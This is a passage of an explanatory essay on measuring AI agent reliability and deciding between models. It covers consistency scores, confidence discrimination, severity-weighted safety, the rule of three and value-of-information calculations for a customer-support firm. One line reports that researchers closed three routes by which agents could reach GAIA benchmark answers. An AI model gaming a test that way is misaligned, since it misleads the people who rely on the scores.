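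Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when a request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same researchers run, describes what changed when they added newer models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. The researchers also closed three routes by which agents could reach GAIA's answers, and corrected their measure of consistency after four outside readers found a mistake in it. The corrected score for a task with success rate p is:

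consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 when all five runs have the same result, 0.36 when four do, and 0.04 when three do. The earlier formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results. The corrected formula slightly overstates consistency when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs it would score 0.2 on average.

The formula also gives high scores to agents that fail consistently. The tracker's least accurate agent, at 16.7%, scores 0.80 for consistency of outcomes, while an agent that is right half the time scores 0.55. A consistency score is therefore of little use without the accuracy score.

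Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability range is narrow partly because of how the researchers built the index. Weak agents get credit for failing consistently, and 12 of the 15 already score above 0.9 for robustness, which leaves little room to improve. The six most reliable agents on the tracker are also the six most accurate. The data give stronger support to the claim that an accurate agent can still be unreliable than to any exact comparison of how fast accuracy and reliability are improving.

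*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study by some of the same researchers, compared five OpenAI models in one harness on 39 tasks that involved re-running the code behind a scientific paper. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent. Five agents are too few to establish that accuracy and consistency generally rise together, and all five were close to the top of the scale, where there is little room for inconsistency.

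Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly consistent, but note that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They also agree that consistency is not always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be a poor one. Their evidence is limited to two benchmarks, with one harness for each. They also set the temperature to 0 wherever the model allowed it, which may make agents look more reliable than they are at normal settings.

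### Whether a system's confidence can pick out its failures

If the firm can't tell from a ticket's subject whether the system will fail, it could have the system report its confidence in each answer and send the least confident answers to staff. This works only if confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property called discrimination. A system that is 70% accurate and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its accuracy, but its confidence scores don't help the firm choose which answers to check.

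Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The 15 agents on the tracker score from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent has one of the two lowest scores. Calibration has improved in recent models, but discrimination has improved only on τ-bench.

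Nadgir and colleagues found confidence even less informative. Their agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%, and none seemed better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A firm that plans to route tickets by confidence should therefore check on its own tickets whether low confidence goes with wrong answers.

### Easy questions, asked many times

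The newest models have been tested most thoroughly for consistency on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 simple problems, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following an unusual formatting rule, and three close variations of each, for 544 questions in all. Eighteen models answered every question six times. The researchers then calculated the chance that a model would answer a problem and its three variations correctly four times each, or 16 out of 16.

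The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged only 86% on the 16-attempt measure. Small differences in accuracy grew much larger:

| Model | One attempt | All of four attempts at one question | All 16 attempts at a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
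| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's score hardly drops between one attempt and four, so it is close to the steady system in the example, and the 86% does not measure erratic behaviour. Most of its failures are on questions it gets wrong every time, and it fails any family that contains one of them. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes failed.

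Steady failures are hard to predict, which weakens the case for routing them to people. Among the 12 best models, failures within a family were usually confined to one of its four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Models failed it in 78 of 108 attempts, and failed the other three questions 11 times in total. Someone who knew only the type of question could not have predicted which version models would fail. The support firm might likewise find that a system handles nearly all refund tickets well but always fails on one wording.

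The scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. Answering a question correctly on all 16 attempts is also a demanding standard for people. Human testers answered the original questions once each and got 90.8% right, but nobody measured how often a person would be right all 16 times. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, so the text questions are more relevant to a firm whose tickets are all text. On those questions, the top nine models scored 83% to 97% by the 16-attempt measure.

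A buyer can sometimes improve consistency by raising a model's reasoning effort setting. Going from low to maximum effort increased Claude Sonnet 5.5's 16-attempt score from 35.3% to 67.6%, but more effort made no clear difference for Gemini 4 Neon.

### Failures of different severity

Two systems with equal error rates and equal consistency can do very different amounts of harm. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents, each 80% accurate. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, which takes seconds to fix. The other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. An accuracy score counts all of these failures equally.

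Accuracy can also miss a dangerous action. In another of their examples, an airline agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller offered a booking reference. The task counts as a success because the caller was the real customer, but a thief who guessed a reference number could have changed the booking the same way.

Their safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the breaches are:

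safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

An LLM judge rates the severity of each violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The newest models broke rules much less often, and serious violations were rare.

An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99 on this formula, and so does one with severe violations in 1% of tasks. The formula weights a severe violation only four times as heavily as a minor one, although deleting a company's customer records may be thousands of times worse than misfiling a document. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a common pattern in AI agents, in which most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. It also adds a fifth dimension, recoverability, which is how well a system can return to a safe state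 after a failure.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't offset a rare disaster. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps all its measures separate and requires testers to set a minimum for each before the runs begin. The support firm could do the same, for example by separately counting wrong opening hours, wrong refunds and disclosures of another customer's data.

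### How much consistency is enough

The level a firm needs depends heavily on whether a person checks each output before it takes effect. At 90% accuracy, a system that answers 100,000 tickets a month unattended sends out 10,000 wrong replies. If employees read every draft and catch 95% of the errors, 500 get through. Rabanser and colleagues also distinguish assistance from automation, and suggest that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their faults because someone reviews the code. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), they ask evaluators to state which of the two uses a result is meant to support.

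The 95% is an assumption, and reviewers who see hundreds of correct drafts in a row may start approving them unread. If they caught only half of the errors, 5,000 wrong replies a month would reach customers. An erratic system also makes their job harder, because they can't learn which kinds of ticket need a closer look.

Unattended work that takes many steps needs a much lower error rate at each step. If a job has 20 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of success, and one mistake ruins it, the whole job succeeds only 82% of the time.

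### What a test without failures can show

For severe errors, the firm will want a failure rate close to zero, and may be reassured if a trial produces none. How reassured it should be depends on the number of cases. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
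2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per 100,000 tickets at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A trial of 100 tickets with no failures is therefore compatible with 3,000 failures a month. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial can't show that. In a trial of 300 cases, a single failure would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

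The cases must also be independent and similar to the real work. Running 30 tickets ten times each doesn't count as 300 cases, because if the system always fails on a wording that isn't in any of the 30, repeating them won't reveal it.

Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without such an error. The firm can deal with its worst cases more easily by limiting what the system can do. If its payment software blocks any refund above $500 until a supervisor approves it, the model can't issue a larger one by mistake, however often it fails.

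## How to turn uncertain results into a choice

The support firm has to choose a model without being sure which one is better for its tickets. The choice depends on several things leaderboards rarely cover: how well each model would handle those tickets, how much errors and switching would cost, and whether the firm can test further before committing.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, describe this gap in terms of utility, which in economics means the benefit a person gets from a product. A gain in accuracy counts on a leaderboard only if it changes a model's rank, but a user can benefit from any gain. Leaderboards also rank models as if they were free to run, so the top model can be useless to someone who can't afford to run it. Because users want different things, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky want leaderboards to publish each model's size, speed and energy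 use, so that users can weight these figures and re-rank the models for themselves.

Psychologists had already worked out what a hiring test is worth to an employer. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser treated tests as aids to decisions in *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions* (1957), which Green (1958) reviewed the following year. A standard formula associated with their work is:

gain = n · r · s · z − cost of testing

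Here n is the number of people hired, r is the correlation between test scores and job performance, s is the value of one standard deviation of performance, and z is the average test score of those hired, in standard deviations above the applicant average. Suppose r is 0.4, s is $10,000 a year and testing costs $50 per applicant. An employer with ten jobs and 100 applicants gains about $64,000 in the first year. With ten jobs and 11 applicants, the employer gains only about $6,000, because it has to hire nearly everyone. A leaderboard is likewise worth more to a buyer with many very different models to choose from than to one deciding between two close rivals.

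### Net benefit and the break-even gap

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, express a model's price, speed and errors in dollars. Each task costs the user the price of running the model, plus the time spent waiting multiplied by the value of that time, plus the cost of an error if the model makes one. The best model has the lowest expected total.

For two models, the expected net benefit of choosing A over B on one task is:

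net benefit = gap × cost of a failure − extra price

The gap is the difference between their success rates on the buyer's own work. Setting the net benefit to zero gives the break-even gap, the advantage at which the better model just repays its extra cost:

break-even gap = extra price / cost of a failure

Suppose A costs the support firm $0.10 more per ticket than B, and each failed ticket costs $4 in staff time and lost goodwill. The break-even gap in failure rates is $0.10 / $4 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. If A were also slower, and the firm put the cost of the extra waiting at $0.02 per ticket, the break-even gap would rise to 3 points.

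The firm expects A to resolve 1.5 points more of its tickets than B, with a standard deviation of 3 points. This is a judgement. A led by 3.0 points on the benchmark, but the interval around that lead included zero and small leads often don't carry over to other work, so the firm halves the lead and allows for a wide range around it. The choice then takes three steps:

1. A's expected advantage is worth 0.015 × $4 = $0.06 per ticket.
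2. After the extra $0.10, the firm expects to lose $0.04 per ticket by choosing A.
3. Over 100,000 tickets, the expected loss is $4,000 a month.

The firm should therefore buy B, although it thinks A is probably the better model. A would be the better purchase if its extra price fell below $0.06, or if a failed ticket cost more than $0.10 / 0.015 = $6.67.

If the two models cost the same, the break-even gap is zero and A's expected benefit is $6,000 a month. The firm should then buy A, even though A has a 31% chance of being worse. That chance is the share of a bell curve lying more than 1.5 / 3 = 0.5 standard deviations below its average.

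### What an error costs

The cost of a failure is usually the hardest figure to obtain. Zellinger and Thomson estimate it for medical diagnosis from malpractice claims data. They assume that a doctor is sued about once in 100,000 diagnoses, that two-thirds of lawsuits involve a real error, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. An error leads to a lawsuit with probability (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100), or one in 1,500. With an average payout of about $500,000, the expected cost is $333 per error. This estimate includes the hospital's malpractice payouts but not the harm to the patient, so a health service that cares about both should use a much higher figure.

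Their general advice is to use the most powerful model available, because errors probably cost far more than running the model. On 500 hard mathematics questions, models that reason before answering were better value on average once an error cost more than $0.20, assuming that waiting cost nothing. But reasoning models made far fewer errors on those questions. When two models have similar error rates, as A and B do, the more accurate one isn't worth an extra $0.10 even if an error costs $4.

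*When is a better LLM worth paying for?* (2026) analyses a case in which a cheaper model wins. Random noise causes most of the error, and the buyer pays for enough answers to reach a given precision by averaging them. To compete with the best cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 5's price would have had to fall by a factor of 3.9, from $3.158 to about $0.82. A buyer can't average away errors in customer-service replies, since each customer gets only one reply.

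### Whether the lead has to be significant

At equal prices, the firm would buy A even though the estimate is only half a standard deviation above zero, too small to be significant in any conventional test. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued against using such tests to choose between health treatments. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* restates the position that rules of inference are arbitrary and that the choice should depend only on which option has the higher average net benefit, whether or not the difference is significant.

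*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes a statistician who faces almost the same choice as the firm. The statistician has a train to catch and can take either of two buses. One reaches the station in time on 70% of trips and the other on 67%, a difference that is far from statistically significant (p = 0.6). The buses are otherwise equal, and the statistician can't wait for more data. The first bus is the sensible choice, and would be even if the difference were half a point. Someone who has to choose will end up with one of the options, even when a researcher could decline to draw a conclusion.

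Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, gives an example in which the two approaches set very different thresholds. A company is considering an innovation that costs $10,000. Before testing, it expects a benefit of zero, with a standard deviation of $100,000. If an experiment then estimates the benefit with a standard error of $100,000, the prior belief and the experiment deserve equal weight, so the company should halve the estimate. It should therefore adopt the innovation if the estimate is above $20,000. A test of whether the benefit differs from zero would require an estimate of $196,000.

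The economist Charles Manski reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any prior belief. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (Manski, 2026) lists three faults in using hypothesis tests to choose treatments. The tests usually allow a 5% chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment but a 10% to 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it, with no reason for the difference. They don't account for how much harm each mistake does. The standard theory also covers only two options. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) adds that when the evidence fits several hypotheses, a decision-maker can act without accepting one and rejecting the others.

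Manski proposes judging a decision rule by its regret, the expected loss from not having picked the best option:

regret = probability of choosing the worse option × loss from choosing it

The probability depends on the true gap, which is unknown. The minimax-regret criterion therefore compares rules by their largest regret across all possible true gaps and selects the rule with the smallest maximum.

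Manski and Tetenov (2020), in *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs*, analyzed an early trial of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir. Of the 99 patients given the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 who received only standard care. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial's report concluded that there was no benefit. Manski and Tetenov calculated that, in a trial with 100 patients per group, adopting a new treatment only when its advantage is significant can lead to an expected death rate up to 7.1 percentage points higher than under the better treatment. If doctors instead adopt whichever treatment did better in the trial, the expected rate is at most 1.2 points higher. The significance rule would need about 4,000 patients per group to bring its maximum down to that level.

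The much larger Recovery trial in the UK later found that lopinavir–ritonavir did not reduce deaths, so following the best estimate would have been a mistake here. One case can't settle which rule does better on average, but following the best estimate does mean adopting more useless treatments in order to reject fewer good ones.

The support firm can make the same comparison when the two models have the same price. Suppose it sets aside its prior judgement and tests both models on 500 of its own tickets, with a standard error of 1.94 points, the same as on the benchmark. Each point of difference between the models is worth 0.01 × $4 × 100,000 = $4,000 a month.

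| Rule | True lead of the better model in the worst case | Chance of choosing the worse model | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy whichever did better | 1.5 points | 23% | $1,300 |
| Buy A only if its lead is significant | 3.2 points | 62% | $8,000 |

The significance rule's worst case is about six times as bad, much as in the drug trial.

Minimax regret differs from maximin, which picks the option with the best worst outcome, because it also counts the loss from missing a better model. If the firm already knew how B performed and A might be worse, maximin would favour B, however large A's likely advantage. If the gap could be anywhere from −4 to 7 points and the firm had no other evidence, then at equal prices choosing A could cost it up to $16,000 a month and choosing B up to $28,000, so minimax regret favours A. With A's extra $0.10, the figures become $26,000 and $18,000,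 so it favours B. Both answers match those from expected net benefit, but they depend entirely on the two extremes, and a firm that thought −10 was possible would choose B at either price.

The argument against significance tests applies only when the options are otherwise equal, or when the net benefit already includes every difference that matters. Vickers and colleagues also accept using tests earlier, to decide which options are worth comparing. For example, a doctor would compare the costs and side effects of two drugs only after trials had shown that both work.

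### What more information is worth

A weak result may be a reason to keep testing, even if it isn't a reason to reject A. *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis* (Claxton, Neumann and colleagues, 2001) separates the question of which option is best from whether to gather more evidence. To decide whether to gather more, an analyst estimates how much the new evidence could improve the decision.

The upper limit is the expected value of perfect information. *A cost-effectiveness analysis of a preventive exercise program* defines it as the expected net benefit with perfect information minus the expected net benefit of the best choice without it. If A's net benefit follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, then:

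value of perfect information = σ · φ(μ/σ) − |μ| · Φ(−|μ|/σ)

Here φ is the height of a standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the curve below it. For the support firm at the $0.10 price difference:

1. The average μ is −$4,000 a month.
2. The standard deviation σ is 3 points × $4,000 = $12,000 a month.
3. The first term is 12,000 × 0.3774 = $4,529.
4. The second term is 4,000 × 0.3694 = $1,478.
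5. The difference is about $3,050 a month.

There is a 37% chance that A's true lead exceeds 2.5 points, in which case switching from B to A would gain the firm about $8,260 a month on average. In the other 63% of cases, perfect information would only confirm that B was the right choice. At equal prices, perfect information would be worth less, about $2,370 a month, because the firm would be further from indifference between A and B.

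No real test gives perfect information. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls the benefit expected from a particular set of new data the expected value of sample information. To calculate it, the firm replaces its standard deviation of 3 points with the amount by which it expects the test to move its estimate:

s = 3² / √(3² + SE²)

SE is the test's standard error, in points. The table assumes that the results vary as much as they did on the benchmark, that the firm draws the tickets at random from its own work, that each ticket costs $5 to prepare and grade, and that the contract lasts a year.

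| Tickets tested | Value per month | Value over a year | Cost of test | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,170 | $14,100 | $500 | $13,600 |
| 500 | $2,330 | $28,000 | $2,500 | $25,500 |
| 2,000 | $2,830 | $34,000 | $10,000 | $24,000 |

A test of 500 tickets gives the firm about three-quarters of the value of perfect information, and testing another 1,500 would cost more than it is worth. A firm with a hundredth of the volume would gain only about $280 a year from the 500-ticket test, so it should buy B without running the test.

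The same method shows which facts aren't worth checking. Suppose the firm doesn't know whether a failed ticket costs $2 or $6 and considers both equally likely. A's expected advantage of 1.5 points is worth $0.03 or $0.09 per ticket, less than its extra price of $0.10 either way. Learning the true cost by itself has no value to the firm because it wouldn't change the decision.

These calculations depend on the firm's starting estimate of 1.5 points with a standard deviation of 3, and another buyer might reasonably choose a different one. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) avoids the need for a starting estimate by using minimax regret. The decision-maker adopts the new option if the estimate from the data is clearly positive, rejects it if the estimate is clearly negative, and collects more data if it falls in between. The width of that middle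 range depends on how much the data cost. The paper also defines an "abstention value", the cost at which further testing stops being worthwhile, which can be calculated from just the estimate and its standard error.

When a follow-up study would be as precise as the first, the usual cutoff of 1.96 standard errors is right only if the follow-up costs about 0.15% of the value of one standard error. For the support firm at equal prices, one standard error of 1.94 points is worth about $93,000 over a year, so testing until the result is significant would make sense only if grading another 500 tickets cost about $140. At $2,500, the firm should settle for weaker evidence. As further data gets more expensive, the middle zone shrinks, until the best rule is to follow the estimate.

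Uncertainty can also be concentrated in a few decisions that justify much more research, while most are already clear enough to act on. Epanomeritakis and Viviano applied their method to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming that each would lead to a $10 million rollout. The break-even cost of a further study had a median of about $3,500 but an average of $310,000. At $500,000 per follow-up, only three of the programmes justified one.

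### Switching costs and reversibility

The case for a higher bar often starts from the fact that the options are rarely equal, because one of them is already in place. A firm that uses B would have to rewrite its instructions, retrain its staff and connect A to its software. These costs are real, but they belong in the net benefit. A one-off switching cost raises the break-even gap by:

switching cost / (number of tickets over the contract × cost of a failure)

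The firm can choose between A and B without a significance test by comparing A's expected lead with the lead it needs to break even. If the two have the same price and switching costs $60,000, A must lead by $60,000 / (1,200,000 × $4), or 1.25 points, to break even over a one-year contract. Its expected lead of 1.5 points just exceeds that, for an expected gain of $12,000. Over six months, A would need a lead of 2.5 points, so the firm should stay with B.

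An unrecoverable cost also makes testing more valuable. In the one-year case, switching has a 47% chance of losing money. Testing 500 tickets first would raise the expected gain by about $42,000, because the firm could avoid spending the $60,000 if A performed poorly. The supporters of a higher bar are therefore right that the firm shouldn't switch yet, but only because it can run a cheap test first. If no test were possible, the firm should switch.

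When a choice is easy to reverse, by contrast, it can make sense to try the option that looks worse. In the case where A costs $0.10 more, the firm should buy B. But if A is easy to connect and to drop, the firm could send it 5,000 tickets for one month, at an expected loss of 5,000 × $0.04 = $200. If it recorded outcomes for all 100,000 tickets, it could estimate the gap between the models with a standard error of about 0.7 points. That information would be worth about $2,900 in each of the remaining 11 months, so the firm should run the trial.

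Health economists distinguish "approval with research", in which patients get a treatment while researchers collect more data, from "only in research", in which the authority delays its decision until it has the data (*An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information*). Large costs that can't be recovered are a reason to wait, even if the authority could later withdraw its approval.

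Repeated checks can also lead a company to reject a new option too early, while it is still improving. *The Challenger* (Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that already uses one predictive model and is training a rival on a new source of data. At each review, the company can switch, discard the rival or keep collecting data. In the paper's credit-scoring case, a rule that used only current results could discard a promising rival because the first estimates were noisy. A rule that also projected the rival's recent improvement came close to the best possible result. But a slowly improving rival may not be worth further testing even if it would eventually win, because the company pays for data and retraining in the meantime.

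### Severe harm

The $4 cost is an average, so it can hide the errors that matter most. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 models on 15,000 questions, with a penalty for wrong answers that varied by question. From groups of four questions, LLM judges picked those where a mistake would do the most and the least harm, and the researchers converted these choices into penalties. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L, the penalty for that question. Refusing a question that has an answer loses 2 points, and refusing one that can't be answered earns 1.

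If a question has an answer and the model has probability p of getting it right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. That is better than refusing when:

p ≥ (L − 2) / (1 + L)

The model should answer if it is at least 40% sure when a mistake is penalised 4 points, and at least 94% sure when the penalty is 50. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 61.7%, but Gemini had the higher utility score (0.823 against 0.730, on a scale from 0 to 1) because it more often refused when it should have. Half of the questions required a refusal, which favours cautious models, so the order might be reversed for a buyer whose customers mostly ask answerable questions.

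For the support firm, suppose that disclosing one customer's data to another costs $20,000. At equal prices, A's expected advantage is $6,000 a month, which would disappear if A made 0.3 more such disclosures a month than B, or about one more every 3.3 months. By the rule of three, the firm would need about a million tickets without a disclosure to rule out a rate of 0.3 a month for A alone, so a 500-ticket test provides almost no evidence about it.

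There is a strong case for requiring more evidence here, because the estimated difference in tickets resolved leaves out most of the expected cost. A significance test on that difference wouldn't help, because even conclusive evidence that A resolves more tickets wouldn't show how often it discloses customers' records. The firm needs separate evidence about severe errors, or software that prevents the model from seeing other customers' records.

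Expected net benefit can also be a poor guide when a single loss would be ruinous. Gelman's example assumes that the sums are small for the company, so that losing $100,000 is exactly as bad as gaining $100,000 is good. A small firm that one lawsuit could bankrupt should treat bankruptcy as worse than its dollar cost, and may reasonably accept a lower average return to avoid it.

### Selective reporting and accountability

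Following the best estimate makes sense only if it was produced and reported honestly. Manski and Tetenov defend judging old and new treatments by the same standard when trials compare carefully chosen treatments, involve no financial conflict of interest and report every outcome that matters to patients. AI developers that publish scores for their own models have a conflict of interest and often choose which results to report.

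This is the winner's curse again, and it can be as large as A's lead. If A is no better than B, but A's developer compares them on ten separate sets of 500 tasks and publishes only the best result, the published result will show A ahead by 3.0 points on average.

Requiring a significant lead gives some protection against selective reporting. At least one of the ten results would almost certainly favour A, but there is only a 22% chance that at least one would favour it significantly. That is still far higher than the 2.5% chance for a single honest test. A buyer who knows how many attempts there were can do better by correcting the estimate and then following it. When the buyer doesn't know, a strict threshold is a crude but reasonable defence, and the firm's own test is a better one because the developer can't choose which results the firm sees.

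Accountability is another reason to use fixed standards. A manager who spends other people's money may have to show that the choice wasn't a favour to a supplier, and an outsider can easily check whether a difference was statistically significant. The manager could get the same protection by writing down the cost of a failure, the prices and the decision rule before seeing the results. That takes more work, and colleagues may dispute the $4, but they would be arguing about something that affects the decision. Manski accepts that putting the burden of proof on a new treatment may be reasonable when the existing one is known to work well. That condition holds for a firm with years of good results from its present system, but not for one choosing between two unfamiliar models.

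### One threshold for everyone

A regulator usually has to set one standard for many products and users, whose costs differ widely. If A costs $0.10 more per task than B, the break-even gap in success rate is 10 percentage points for a user who loses $1 on each failure and 0.1 points for one who loses $100, so no single required lead would suit both.

Claxton (1999), in *Bayesian Approaches to the Value of Information*, makes this objection to drug regulation, using four imaginary treatments that differ only in how much is already known about them, how much a trial costs and how many patients could benefit. If a year of healthy life is worth $50,000, the value of perfect information ranges from $9.8 million to $104.8 million. The best size for a further trial ranges from no trial to more than 2,100 patients. A regulator that asked for the same evidence in all four cases would delay some good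 treatments and approve others too soon.

A commentary from FEE, a free-market advocacy group, reports another analysis that varied the significance level by disease. The best level was 27.9% for one group of desperate patients and 1.2% for prostate cancer, compared with a standard 2.5%. The desperate patients had little to lose from taking an ineffective drug and a lot to lose from missing one that worked.

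But regulators also deal with applicants who know more about their products than the regulator does. In Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, a significance test is a way to discourage bad applications. A developer with a useless product has a probability α of passing by luck, where α is the significance level. Its expected profit from trying is α × (benefit of approval) − (cost of the trial), which is negative if:

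α < cost of the trial / benefit of approval

If the cutoff is strict enough, developers that know their products don't work have no reason to apply. For an average late-stage drug trial, that cutoff is about 15%, much more lenient than the usual standard. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) gives the same guideline.

This reasoning calls for a much stricter test for AI benchmarks, because they are cheap to run. If a benchmark run costs $20,000 and approval is worth $20 million, α has to be below 0.1%, and lower still if developers can retry after failing. So a regulator may be right to demand stronger evidence than a buyer would need for the same model. The regulator has to set a rule that developers will try to beat, whereas the buyer can estimate its own costs and choose its own test.

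That reply justifies a strict bar for approval, where a bad product harms people who had no say in the choice, but it doesn't justify making every buyer wait for a significant lead before preferring one approved model to another. A regulator could set a minimum standard for severe errors and require developers to publish all their results with standard errors. Buyers could then choose among the approved models using their own prices and failure costs.

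## How buyers and public bodies test before they commit

The support firm calculated that it was better off testing A and B on its own tickets before choosing. Many people who build and buy AI systems also see public scores as a starting point. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States about how they use benchmarks, of whom eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy.

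All 19 people used scores to compare models. Researchers often treated a higher score as success in itself, but people in product and policy work usually wanted more evidence before they acted. One software developer had never seen a benchmark lead anyone to launch a product or cancel a launch. A scientist at another company got nervous whenever colleagues called a product ready based on a benchmark.

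A low score could also end a project, while a high one was rarely enough to decide the matter. That is reasonable if a benchmark tests something necessary but not sufficient for the job. Suppose one in five models would suit the support firm, and that 95% of suitable models and 40% of unsuitable ones pass a benchmark threshold. A model that fails then has only a 2% chance of being suitable, so the firm can safely drop it. A model that passes has a 37% chance, up from 20% before the test but still less than even.

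Benchmarks worked best for the interviewees when the metric closely matched the job. People who built speech recognition were content with word error rate because their product is meant to get the words right.

Hardy and colleagues interviewed a small sample in September 2024 and found some of the participants through referrals. The chief information officers in the survey that Ganhotra cites routinely used outside scores. That need not conflict with the interviews, because buyers can use a score to draw up a shortlist without basing their final choice on it. Some of the product teams that found public benchmarks inadequate had built their own, and one company had its staff inspect the outputs by hand.

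### Setting the rule before seeing the results

A buyer's own test should begin with a written statement of what the buyer will do with each possible result. The support firm wants to know whether A is worth an extra $0.10 per ticket, which requires a lead of at least 2.5 points. It already expects a lead of 1.5 points, with a standard deviation of 3, and the test should adjust that estimate instead of replacing it:

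new estimate = w × measured lead + (1 − w) × 1.5

w = 3² / (3² + SE²)

With three runs of each model on 500 tickets, the standard error is about 1.5 points if the tickets vary as much as the benchmark's tasks did. In that case w is 0.8, and the new estimate reaches 2.5 points when the measured lead is 2.75 points. The firm therefore writes down that it will buy A if A gets at least 42 more of its 1,500 replies right than B does, and B otherwise.

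Without a written rule, it is easy to adjust the assumptions after seeing the result. If A leads by 2.2 points, the new estimate is 2.06, which is below the break-even gap, so the firm should buy B. But a manager who likes A can argue that a failed ticket costs $5, not $4, which lowers the break-even gap to 2.0 and favors A. The $5 figure may be right, but the firm should settle it before anyone knows which model it helps.

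The written rule should also include the minimum standards for severe errors and a maximum response time for each model.

### Choosing the candidates and the tickets

Public results can narrow the field to two or three models. The firm should add whatever it uses now, since a new model has to beat that as well. A longer list takes more work to grade and makes it more likely that the top scorer won by luck.

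The tickets should be a random draw from recent work, with one adjustment. Rare but expensive cases would hardly appear in a random 500, so the firm may want to include more of them and then weight the results back to their real share:

| Type of ticket | Share of real work | Tickets in the test | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 400 | 72% | 70% |
| Disputed refund | 4% | 100 | 50% | 62% |

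A plain average over the 500 tickets puts B ahead, 68.4% to 67.6%. When the scores are weighted by the real mix of work, A leads 71.1% to 69.7%. The breakdown also suggests using A for ordinary tickets and sending disputes to B or to staff.

### Running and grading

Both models should answer the same tickets in the software the firm will use, with the firm's own instructions, time limits and customer database. The firm should disconnect the payment system so that a test refund doesn't pay anyone. It should alternate between the models instead of testing them on different days, because a provider may be slower or less reliable on some days. It should also record the exact version of each model.

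Three runs of two models on 500 tickets produce 3,000 replies. At three minutes each, grading them by hand takes 150 hours, so the firm will be tempted to use an LLM judge. The firm first needs to compare the judge's grades with those of experienced staff who don't know which model wrote which reply. If the grades differ, the grading rules may be unclear. One policy researcher whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed gave experts a tool that let them change a scoring guide and see how the grades changed.

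A judge with the same error rates for both models mostly narrows the gap between them. If it passes 10% of bad replies and fails 5% of good ones, it shrinks every gap by 15%, so a true lead of 3.0 points appears as about 2.6. Errors that favour one model are worse because they can reverse the ranking. Suppose A's true rate is 71% and B's is 68%, and the judge still fails 5% of good replies from each but passes 20% of B's bad replies and only 10% of A's. It would report 70.4% for A and 71.0% for B.

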